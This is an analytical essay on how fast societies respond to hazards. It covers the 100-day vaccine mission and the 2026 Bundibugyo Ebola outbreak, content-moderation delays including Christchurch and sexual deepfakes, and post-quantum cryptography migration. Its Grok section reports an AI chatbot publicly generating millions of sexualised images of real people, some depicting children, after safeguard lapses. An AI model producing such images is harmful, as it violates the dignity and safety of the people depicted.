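CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit* describes the best-known proposal, a library of prototype vaccines for the 25 families of viruses known to infect people. Researchers would develop a vaccine against one or more members of each family and learn which viral protein to target, what dose to use and what side effects to expect. When a related virus appeared, they would replace the genetic instructions for that protein and keep the rest of the vaccine. This would save the few days of design and some of the laboratory and early trial work.

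Hospitals can also agree on trial plans and train staff in advance, so that a trial can begin as soon as doses are available. Manufacturers can keep ready production lines that can switch from one vaccine to another. GloPID-R's *The need for speed* recommends placing such factories close to likely outbreaks, which would also shorten delivery times.

Regulators can save the most time by agreeing beforehand what evidence they will accept. An efficacy trial normally has to wait until enough participants fall ill to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. If scientists know that a certain level of antibodies reliably predicts protection (a *correlate of protection*), a trial can measure antibodies a few weeks after vaccination instead. Few correlates are widely accepted, according to the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat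 (IPPS), which tracks the Mission. Researchers established no new ones in the year the report covers.

### Waits that more money cannot remove

Preparation can remove time spent on contracts, recruitment and paperwork, but immune responses and some side effects still take weeks to develop. In 2020 the US regulator wanted at least two months of follow-up for half of a trial's participants after their last dose. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, so these two waits took about 88 days and would have left about 12 days of a 100-day target for everything else.

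The number of participants also limits what a trial can detect. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one such case. Giving it to 30,000 people raises the chance to 95%. Larger trials can run for the same length of time, but they need more doses and staff.

Problems can appear even after a normal approval. US regulators approved Valneva's vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya in 2023, then suspended the approval in August 2025 after serious adverse events, mostly in people over 65. IPPS mentions the case in its review of progress towards the Mission.

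Follow-up of volunteers and a large enough safety trial are therefore the stages that developers cannot safely cut for a vaccine meant for billions of healthy people. A 100-day vaccine would have to rely partly on safety data from earlier vaccines built the same way, and regulators would have to keep watching for side effects as people received it. Accepting less evidence is much easier to justify for someone just exposed to a virus that kills half its victims.

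### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease. Scientists had known of the virus since 2007, but there was no licensed vaccine for it, though there was one, Ervebo, for the related Zaire virus. In *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, Jimenez and Nsofor (2026) attribute the lack of a vaccine to too little investment rather than inadequate technology. Researchers made candidate vaccines quickly once they had funding, which supports this explanation.

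Part of the delay was in identifying cases. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) reports that the most common rapid test in the area detected Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo, so cases took substantially longer to confirm and isolate.

The early response was fast. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland (2026) report that CEPI activated six standing networks, including ones for manufacturing, trials and regulation, within three days of the international emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials of Oxford University's candidate in 14 days. The first volunteers received a vaccine 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

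Efficacy testing took much longer to begin. The Serum Institute had stockpiled around 620,000 doses by 23 July, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026). The first participant in the efficacy trial received the Oxford vaccine on 30 November, 130 days later. Even Ervebo, already licensed for the Zaire virus, did not enter the trial until October. Setting up the trial and completing the early safety tests evidently delayed the response more than making the vaccine did.

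The first Oxford dose in the efficacy trial came 199 days after the outbreak was declared. In 2020, Moderna's efficacy trial also started 199 days after the release of the Covid-19 genome. The comparison is rough, because the Ebola trial has to find and vaccinate each patient's contacts during an emergency, while Moderna could recruit volunteers through American clinics. But it gives little sign that five years of the Mission have shortened this part of the lag.

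Confirmed cases rose from 359 in early June (allAfrica, *The Hunt for a New Ebola Vaccine*, 2026) to 12,366 on 29 November, including 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026), doubling about every five weeks on average. Nobody yet knows how many of those people an earlier vaccine would have saved, because neither Ervebo nor the new candidates have been shown to protect against Bundibugyo. Lurie and Kelland warn that contact tracing and case reporting are too weak to support an effective rollout.

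### Funding between outbreaks

IPPS concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on Covid-19 tests, treatments and vaccines fell by 18% in the 2024 financial year, and funding for the other priority diseases IPPS tracks fell by 29%. Research on H5N1 bird flu, which has spread through American poultry and cattle, received about $50 million, similar to what research on SARS and MERS received before Covid-19.

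The US government was the largest funder for 10 of the 13 diseases, so its cuts in 2025 were especially damaging. In August 2025 BARDA, the US agency that funds medical defences against emergencies, ended 22 projects on mRNA, the technology in the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. The agency valued the cuts at $500 million, though IPPS thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid out. mRNA is one of the Mission's main technologies because developers can quickly adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus. The US also closed a vaccine programme called Project NextGen and a group of research centres looking for antiviral drugs. Britain, France and Germany announced cuts to global health spending as well.

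The retreat has been only partial. The US State Department helps fund CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, which supports an mRNA vaccine from Moderna alongside the Oxford one, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). CEPI is seeking another $2.5 billion for its work from 2027 to 2031. In September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced that Norway and Britain had pledged up to $240 million between them, about a tenth of that sum.

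Barnsley and colleagues value the years of life that a 100-day Covid-19 vaccine would have saved at $14.35 trillion, more than 5,000 times the funding CEPI is seeking. This comparison understates the Mission's cost, because governments would also have to pay for factories, health systems and vaccine purchases. Even so, the potential benefit is so large that a modest chance of success would justify much more spending. But governments have to pay in years without a pandemic, when the programmes are easy to cut.

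### What AI could speed up

IPPS expects AI to help choose vaccine targets, search for existing drugs that work against a new virus, and monitor disease. It also warns that AI design tools could make it easier to create new or modified pathogens. Its report doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

The Covid-19 timeline suggests that faster vaccine design during an outbreak would save very little time, because design took only three days. AI could help more by detecting outbreaks sooner, or by helping researchers build the library of prototype vaccines before they need it. It might also identify correlates of protection, but researchers would still have to confirm them in people, and AI cannot make volunteers' immune systems respond faster.

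If AI made design equally fast for attackers designing a pathogen and defenders designing a vaccine, the defenders would still need months of trials to show regulators that the vaccine was safe, a requirement attackers would not face. But attackers would also need time to make the pathogen, and controls such as DNA-order screening could stop some of them before anyone needs a vaccine.

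## Removing violent videos and sexual deepfakes

When someone posts a violent video or a fake sexual image on social media, much of the harm can happen within hours. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed more than 2 million Facebook posts from US news sources and found that people stop engaging with a post very soon after it appears. Some viewers also save and repost the content, and their copies stay online after the platform deletes the original.

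A platform has to learn of a harmful post, decide whether it breaks the law or the platform's own rules, and delete it. Deletion is almost instant and applies to every user at once, so nearly all of the lag comes from the first two steps.

### How much harm a late removal prevents

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models a harmful post somewhat like an infectious person. The post prompts other users to publish harmful posts, which prompt more. The model depends on the *potential harm*, n, which is the average number of harmful posts that each one directly prompts, and the *half-life*, which is the time by which half of those have appeared.

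If n is 0.8, the original leads on average to 0.8 further posts, then 0.64, then 0.512 and so on. The total, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. Now suppose moderators remove every harmful post a time t after it appears, when it has prompted only m others on average. The total falls to 1/(1 − m), so:

harm prevented = (n − m) / (1 − m)

To find m, Schneider and Rizoiu assume that attention fades quickly at first and then has a long tail. The share of directly prompted posts still to come at time t is (c/(c + t))^a, where c is the short wait before people respond, which they set at 30 seconds, and a is larger for content that people forget faster. The half-life equals c × (2^(1/a) − 1), so the half-life determines a.

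They cite typical half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, now called X, and 8.8 days for YouTube. For the fast post, a is about 0.178. After a day, 24% of the posts it would directly prompt are still to come, so m is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. Removal then prevents 0.19/0.39, or about 49% of the harm. For the slow post, a is about 0.068, m is 0.34 and removal after a day prevents 70%. Other removal times give:

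| Time to removal | Harm prevented, half-life 24 minutes | Harm prevented, half-life 8.8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 74% |
| 24 hours | 49% | 70% |
| 48 hours | 46% | 69% |
| 7 days | 41% | 67% |

Even instant removal would prevent only 80%, because the original is one of the five posts.

The figures for fast content depend heavily on the long tail of attention. If attention kept halving every 24 minutes, removing the fast post after a day would prevent almost none of its harm, while removing the slow post would still prevent 79%. In the model, moderators also find every copy as quickly as the original. If they instead remove only the original after a day and its copies spread freely, they prevent about 19% of the harm from the fast post and 46% from the slow one.

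Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from late 2022 with hashtags about climate denial and American nationalism. Removal within 24 hours would typically have prevented 29% of the harm for the climate topic and 13% for the nationalism topic. The climate posts were more viral, and removing a viral post prevents more generations of copies. Most of these tweets were presumably lawful, and the model assumes that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way.

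In practice, removal often takes far longer than a day. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses records that platforms filed with the EU during 2024 to estimate the average time from posting to removal of illegal content. The average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. The YouTube figure is a poor guide to removal times for violent or sexual videos, because 92% of the records concern copyright. For non-consensual intimate images on TikTok, the average was also 6 days.

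Platforms also report that they typically act within 24 hours of a complaint. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay is a discovery lag, the time before anyone flags the post. A legal deadline that starts with a complaint cannot shorten that lag.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. According to Facebook's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the 17-minute broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and none of those viewers reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

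By then it was too late to contain the video. Before Facebook knew of it, someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, an anonymous message board. In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies as users tried to upload them, and removed about 300,000 that got through. That is an 80% success rate, but it still let through 75 copies for every view of the original. Rosen doesn't say how many people watched those copies.

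Facebook blocked copies by *hashing*, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with fingerprints of known videos. Some users edited the video to evade detection. Others filmed their screens or recut the footage, which also changed the fingerprint. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching soundtracks as well.

Facebook's software had also failed to recognise the original video. Rosen explains that such systems learn from thousands of examples, which Facebook did not have for attacks like this one, and that a system too quick to flag shootings would overwhelm reviewers with video game footage. Facebook didn't prioritise the first user report either, because it fast-tracked reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they mentioned suicide. Extending the fast track to other kinds of violence was much easier than training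 software to recognise a massacre.

Large platforms share fingerprints of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, so once one company identifies a video, the others can block the same file. After Christchurch, Facebook said it would experiment with sharing web addresses too, and try to improve how companies work together in a crisis. Since June 2022, an EU regulation has given platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after a national authority orders them to.

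Facebook would have met the one-hour deadline in the Christchurch case, since it acted within minutes of hearing from the police. The deadline may matter more for companies that respond slowly or ignore the police. Shared fingerprints probably help more than the deadline against a video that spreads before any authority knows of it, because they can stop a copy before anyone sees it.

### Sexual deepfakes

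A *deepfake* is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. Sexual deepfakes date from late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" shared pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. Reddit banned communities that shared such videos within a few months, in February 2018, according to press coverage cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), but the ban did not address the technique itself.

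Early deepfakes took skill and many pictures of the victim. "Nudify" apps and websites now need one ordinary photograph and a few minutes. People can also download image generators adapted to depict a particular person, and as with other open-weight models, nobody can recall the copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 of these generators, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 that it examined closely, 96% targeted women.

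Victims of sexual deepfakes are increasingly people with no public profile. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 56% of the targets in a sample from the anonymous forum 4chan were not celebrities. One forum can't represent the whole internet, and the sample may undercount images of private people because they circulate in small groups. A celebrity may have staff who search for fakes, but a student may learn of one only after her classmates have seen it.

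### Two ways to report the same kind of image

In 2024, someone who found a sexual deepfake of herself on X could report it as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules banned. If she owned the copyright, she could also report it under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a federal law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid complaint. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested which type of report worked better.

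They used AI to create five fictitious women and a nude image of each, and checked with face-recognition and image-search tools that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images, making 50 posts. Li and colleagues then reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, and watched for three weeks:

| Result | Copyright complaint | Nudity complaint |
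|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two kinds of complaint differed in more than their legal force. X asked for an address, a link to the original and a legal declaration on the copyright form, and for official identification on the nudity form. X may also have ignored the nudity complaints because the images averaged only eight views each, but it removed the copyright images, which had just as few views, within about a day.

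The most likely explanation is liability. A platform that ignores a valid copyright complaint can be sued for the infringement, but in 2024 no federal law penalised it for leaving up an intimate image. X evidently had the staff and software to remove an image in a day when it had enough reason to.

But copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law. It usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, so many victims can't use it. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be the abuser. In tests before the main study, reporting one copy did not lead X to remove an identical one, even from the same account.

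### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became federal law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, whether real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, about eight and a half years after the first sexual deepfakes appeared.

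The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, opened a website that day for complaints about platforms that don't comply, which face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen unnamed companies the next day, and that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the Act. It also points out that nobody knows exactly what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies.

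Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report images on all but Apple's App Store. Some reporting routes were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account. X now has an option that names the Act. These findings don't show how quickly platforms remove images. Repeating the audit on X would be a good test, because the law is the only change that should make nudity complaints as effective as copyright ones.

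Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sexual deepfake sites, shut down after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) estimates how much deepfake posting to expect on three forums without these events, based on activity in each forum's other pornographic sections. Actual posting stayed at or above that level on all three.

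The study concludes that activity moved rather than stopped. That is plausible, although on one forum the increase began before either event, so something else may have contributed. The data end in September 2025, eight months before the removal duty began. The study is therefore evidence that a new criminal law did not deter users of these forums, but it provides little evidence of how well the 48-hour rule works on mainstream platforms.

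### Grok's image editing

In December 2025 xAI let its chatbot Grok edit images on X. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result publicly. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to require getting a tool, finding a picture, generating the fake in private and posting it, and that Grok combined these four steps into one.

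The discovery lag was no more than about ten days. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud) collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that xAI had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them.

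The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok generated. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total.

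CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images depicted children. This estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be about a fifth higher or lower. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. Its total is lower partly because it left out men and children. Both estimates put the volume in the millions within days, though a sexualised image is not necessarily nude or illegal.

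X first restricted image editing on 9 January, by limiting it to paying users. Futurism (2026) notes that those users could still undress people in photographs, and that Grok's website still produced extreme sexual images for free. On 14 January, X restricted the feature itself, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people.

xAI could change Grok for every user at once, like the developers of other hosted models, so it could have deployed an effective restriction within hours. CCDH's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day. The first restriction cut the number of people who could use the feature but left its most harmful use available. Removing images one by one would have been hopeless at that volume, even if the 48-hour rule had already been in force, because each victim would have had to find and report her own.

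To measure what remained after the January restrictions, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They examined the 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image that was still available. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people that a user had explicitly requested, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those examined. The share is 2.94% if requests from users who said they were the person pictured are excluded.

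The fall from 65% to 3% exaggerates the improvement. CCDH counted every sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only those where a user explicitly asked to sexualise a real person. They also could not examine 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed some of the worst. Even so, sexualised images had clearly become less common, and those that remained appeared throughout the period rather than in one burst.

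Many of the remaining requests were for small changes, such as a shorter hem, a more transparent dress or a different pose. A filter that checks each request separately can miss their combined effect. But the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so suspending their accounts might have prevented a lot of the abuse, unless they opened new ones.

Some governments reacted within days. The New York Times reports that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that several countries banned Grok. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

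Formal enforcement has been much slower. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still available on Grok. In September the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. In October Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation.

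An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, eleven months after the flood of Grok deepfakes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. Enforcement seems the larger problem in Grok's case, because the Digital Services Act already required X to deal with such risks. The ban is more useful against nudify websites and apps that are not social networks.

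### Lawful posts removed by mistake

Short deadlines can also lead platforms to remove lawful posts. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the law protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. If a post is worth $10 to a platform and the FTC would penalise one wrongful refusal in a hundred, the expected penalty for refusing a valid complaint is about $531. Removing the post is then cheaper whenever the complaint has more than about a 2% chance of being valid, and checking the complaint would cost extra.

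Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Take It Down Act leads to a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries about malicious complaints against trans people, sex workers who consented to their images, and political speech. President Trump has said he would use the law himself. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives users no formal way to contest a removal.

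The audit on X supports her concern. Li and colleagues filed 25 copyright complaints using invented names and random addresses, and X accepted all of them. The legal pressure that made X respond quickly also led it to remove pictures at the request of fictitious people. Someone could presumably have had a lawful picture removed the same way.

In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, which would have required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. Truong and colleagues explain that the Council objected to making platforms judge legality before a court could, since illegality is often not obvious.

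Evidence on how often deadlines cause wrongful removal is weak. Truong and colleagues cite a report which found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared from selected Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023 were legal. The figures were highest in Germany, which had a 24-hour rule for obviously illegal content. This is consistent with deadlines causing wrongful removal, but the French and Swedish figures were also high, and the report could not distinguish comments removed by a platform from those deleted by page owners or the writers themselves. Platforms may also remove legal comments, such as spam, for breaking platform rules.

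The objection is strongest for hate speech and claims about terrorism, where the same words or footage may be illegal propaganda in one post and news in another. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook banned clips of it even in news reports and posts meant to raise awareness. For intimate images, deleting a lawful picture usually does less harm than leaving up an abusive one, although a sex worker may lose income. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately remove only obvious cases and limit the visibility of the rest while they investigate. Such temporary limits would protect most victims without permanently deleting lawful posts.

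In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, removing the fast post after 24 hours instead of 48 prevents only 3 percentage points more of the harm. It also halves the time moderators have to check the complaint. Removal within an hour prevents 17 points more than removal after 48 hours, but few people can judge a disputed image that quickly. One-hour removal is more realistic for copies of files that a person has already reviewed, because software can match their fingerprints without judging each copy again.

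## Replacing internet cryptography before it is broken

In most of the cases so far, defenders began work on a countermeasure only after they learned of the hazard, but for internet cryptography they already had a replacement. In August 2024 NIST published standards designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers larger than any yet built, so almost all of the remaining work is deployment. That work became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

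### Public keys and quantum computers

Ordinary encryption scrambles a message with a secret key that the sender and recipient share. *Public-key cryptography* lets two computers agree on such a key over a line that anyone can read. Each computer creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one private and publishes the other. To work out the private number from the public one, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that takes ordinary computers far too long. In the RSA system, the problem is finding the two prime factors of a number typically more than 600 digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs much shorter keys. The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which only the holder of the private number can make but anyone can check. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site.

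In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Existing quantum computers are much too small to do this, but NIST invited designs for replacements in 2016. These *post-quantum* algorithms rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. NIST published the first three standards on 13 August 2024, nearly eight years later. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. If NIST had waited for someone to break RSA before it started, the development lag alone could have lasted most of a decade.

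### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the timing problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration to new cryptography takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography. There is a problem if:

x + y > z

Suppose a company sends medical records that must stay secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate, and uses cryptography that someone will break in 12 years. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 17 years, five more than the time until the break. A record sent today is safe because it stops being sensitive two years before the break. But a record sent in year 7, just before the migration ends, must stay secret until year 17 and becomes readable in year 12. The same problem affects everything sent after year 2, so five years of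 traffic becomes readable too early. To avoid this, the company would have to finish migrating within two years, even though the break is 12 years away.

The calculation assumes the company switches everything on the last day. If it moved its traffic at a steady pace over the seven years, only about 1.8 years' worth of traffic would become readable too early. Moving the most sensitive records first would reduce the harm further.

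Encrypted traffic is at risk before the cryptography is broken because an attacker can copy it now and read it later. The copy includes the opening exchange, in which the two computers send each other their public numbers. Once the attacker can work out a private number from a public one, they can reconstruct the shared key and decrypt everything that followed, even if the two computers deleted their keys long ago. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a press release in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose.

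New cryptography can't protect traffic that someone has already copied, whereas a late software patch still protects any machine that hasn't been attacked yet. If the break comes in 6 years instead of 12, any medical records from the past four years that an attacker has copied are already compromised, and even an instant migration could not save them. Deploying the new cryptography on the day the break becomes usable would therefore count as a lag of zero but could still leave a lot of harm.

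Signatures are less urgent in this respect. A forged certificate is useful only while browsers still accept that kind of certificate, so x is close to zero and a seven-year migration would finish in time. Long-lived equipment is the exception, because a satellite or car that checks software updates against a built-in key may need that key to stay trustworthy for 20 years.

### The findings of December 2026

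In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months". The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. An ordinary patch can't remove them, so users need a different algorithm or perhaps a longer key. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both had expected their own migrations to be several years away, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

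The government had already responded on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster transition the same day. Yet in a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

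Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the US through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

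Under Mosca's inequality, it makes sense to tell people to hurry even when there is no immediate threat. If practical attacks are five years away, they don't endanger anyone's bank account this month, but an organisation that needs seven years to migrate is already late.

### Guesses about the weak algorithms

Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms, and Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involves quantum computers. The weaknesses are presumably in public-key cryptography, because the recommended post-quantum standards replace it. Outsiders have had to infer anything further from the NSA's advice.

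In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which protect a large share of web traffic and private messages. His main evidence is a list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for. The passage that Garrett (2026) quotes in *What do we do with keys?* flags elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda also argues that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because nobody has announced enough progress in quantum hardware to make a quantum attack a serious threat.

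Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, objects that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list would probably look the same without a new attack. This is a strong reason not to read much into the list, but there is some other evidence for Valsorda's conclusion. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that a source Schneier considers reliable told him P-256 was broken. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites a *Financial Times* report that RSA is unaffected. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which was briefed on the matter, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are vulnerable. Elliptic curves seem the best guess for what was broken, but Prince's advice is safer for anyone planning a migration.

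Even a confirmed break might not be usable. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would consider the curve broken by a method that took 2^100, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to run it. A method that took 2^80 steps would need two weeks on the same machine. The public statements don't make clear where between these extremes the findings lie, though Whitehouse's remark that exploitation would remain "the domain of national security" suggests an attack that is expensive but perhaps not impossible. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said on 3 December there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' later statement confirms weaknesses but not a practical attack.

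It is also unknown whether anyone else found the weaknesses first. Wang speculates that the NSA has known of a flaw in 256-bit curves since 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its recommended list. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against this, though an official might not reveal such a secret. Soghoian argues that if the NSA kept the flaw secret to exploit it, the rush to migrate was avoidable.

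Secrecy also hampers defenders, because a bank that uses RSA in one system and P-256 in another can't tell which to replace first. Withholding the methods is still reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers immediately, while most system owners would need years to respond. But the methods would have to stay secret for years, and PHP's developers could not keep their secret for 71 days. Every capable research group now knows from the announcement that there is something to find, and Anthropic points out that American labs are not the only capable ones. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, so others may well do the same before most migrations are finished.

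### Progress and deadlines

Deployment has been fastest where a few companies control both ends of a connection. Browsers update themselves, and Cloudflare can change the cryptography for every website that uses its network. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare now use post-quantum key agreement. Whitehouse gives a similar figure, about 70%, for British internet traffic. Both figures are high for standards little more than two years old.

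These figures still overstate how much data is safe. A visitor's connection to Cloudflare can use post-quantum encryption while Cloudflare's connection to the website's own server does not. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes a system that tests which methods each server supports and uses post-quantum ones where it can, but the owner of an old server still has to upgrade it. The 73% figure also excludes automated connections between machines.

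Certificates have barely started to move to post-quantum signatures. Those 73% of connections still use older signatures to prove a website's identity. Post-quantum signatures are much larger, and a site sends several whenever someone connects. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027. Cloudflare (2026) has also moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027.

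Governments are moving more slowly. President Trump signed an order on post-quantum migration in June 2026, 22 months after the standards became available. Kelley (2026), in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*, reports that federal agencies then had to submit migration plans. The order's deadlines are 2030 and 2031, according to *Quantum Threat to Encryption is Now a Federal Procurement Issue*, a press release from the security vendor Qtonic Quantum. Williams (2026), in *Unraveling the Pentagon's quantum problem*, similarly reports that defence agencies have five years. Under the NSA's own rules, new equipment for national security systems must generally support the new algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

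| System | Progress by December 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement with Cloudflare | 73% of human connections | end of 2027 |
| Cloudflare's website certificates | still use older signatures | ready to issue new ones by end of March 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | migration brought forward | first half of 2027 |
| New equipment for US national security systems | – | 1 January 2027 |
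| Important US federal systems | agencies told to submit plans | 2030 and 2031 |
| Highest-priority British systems | – | end of 2030 |

The British deadline has not changed since the discovery, but Whitehouse insisted that it was not optional. NIST (2026) has told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon bring forward the dates for retiring the older algorithms. A 2024 draft would have allowed them until 2035.

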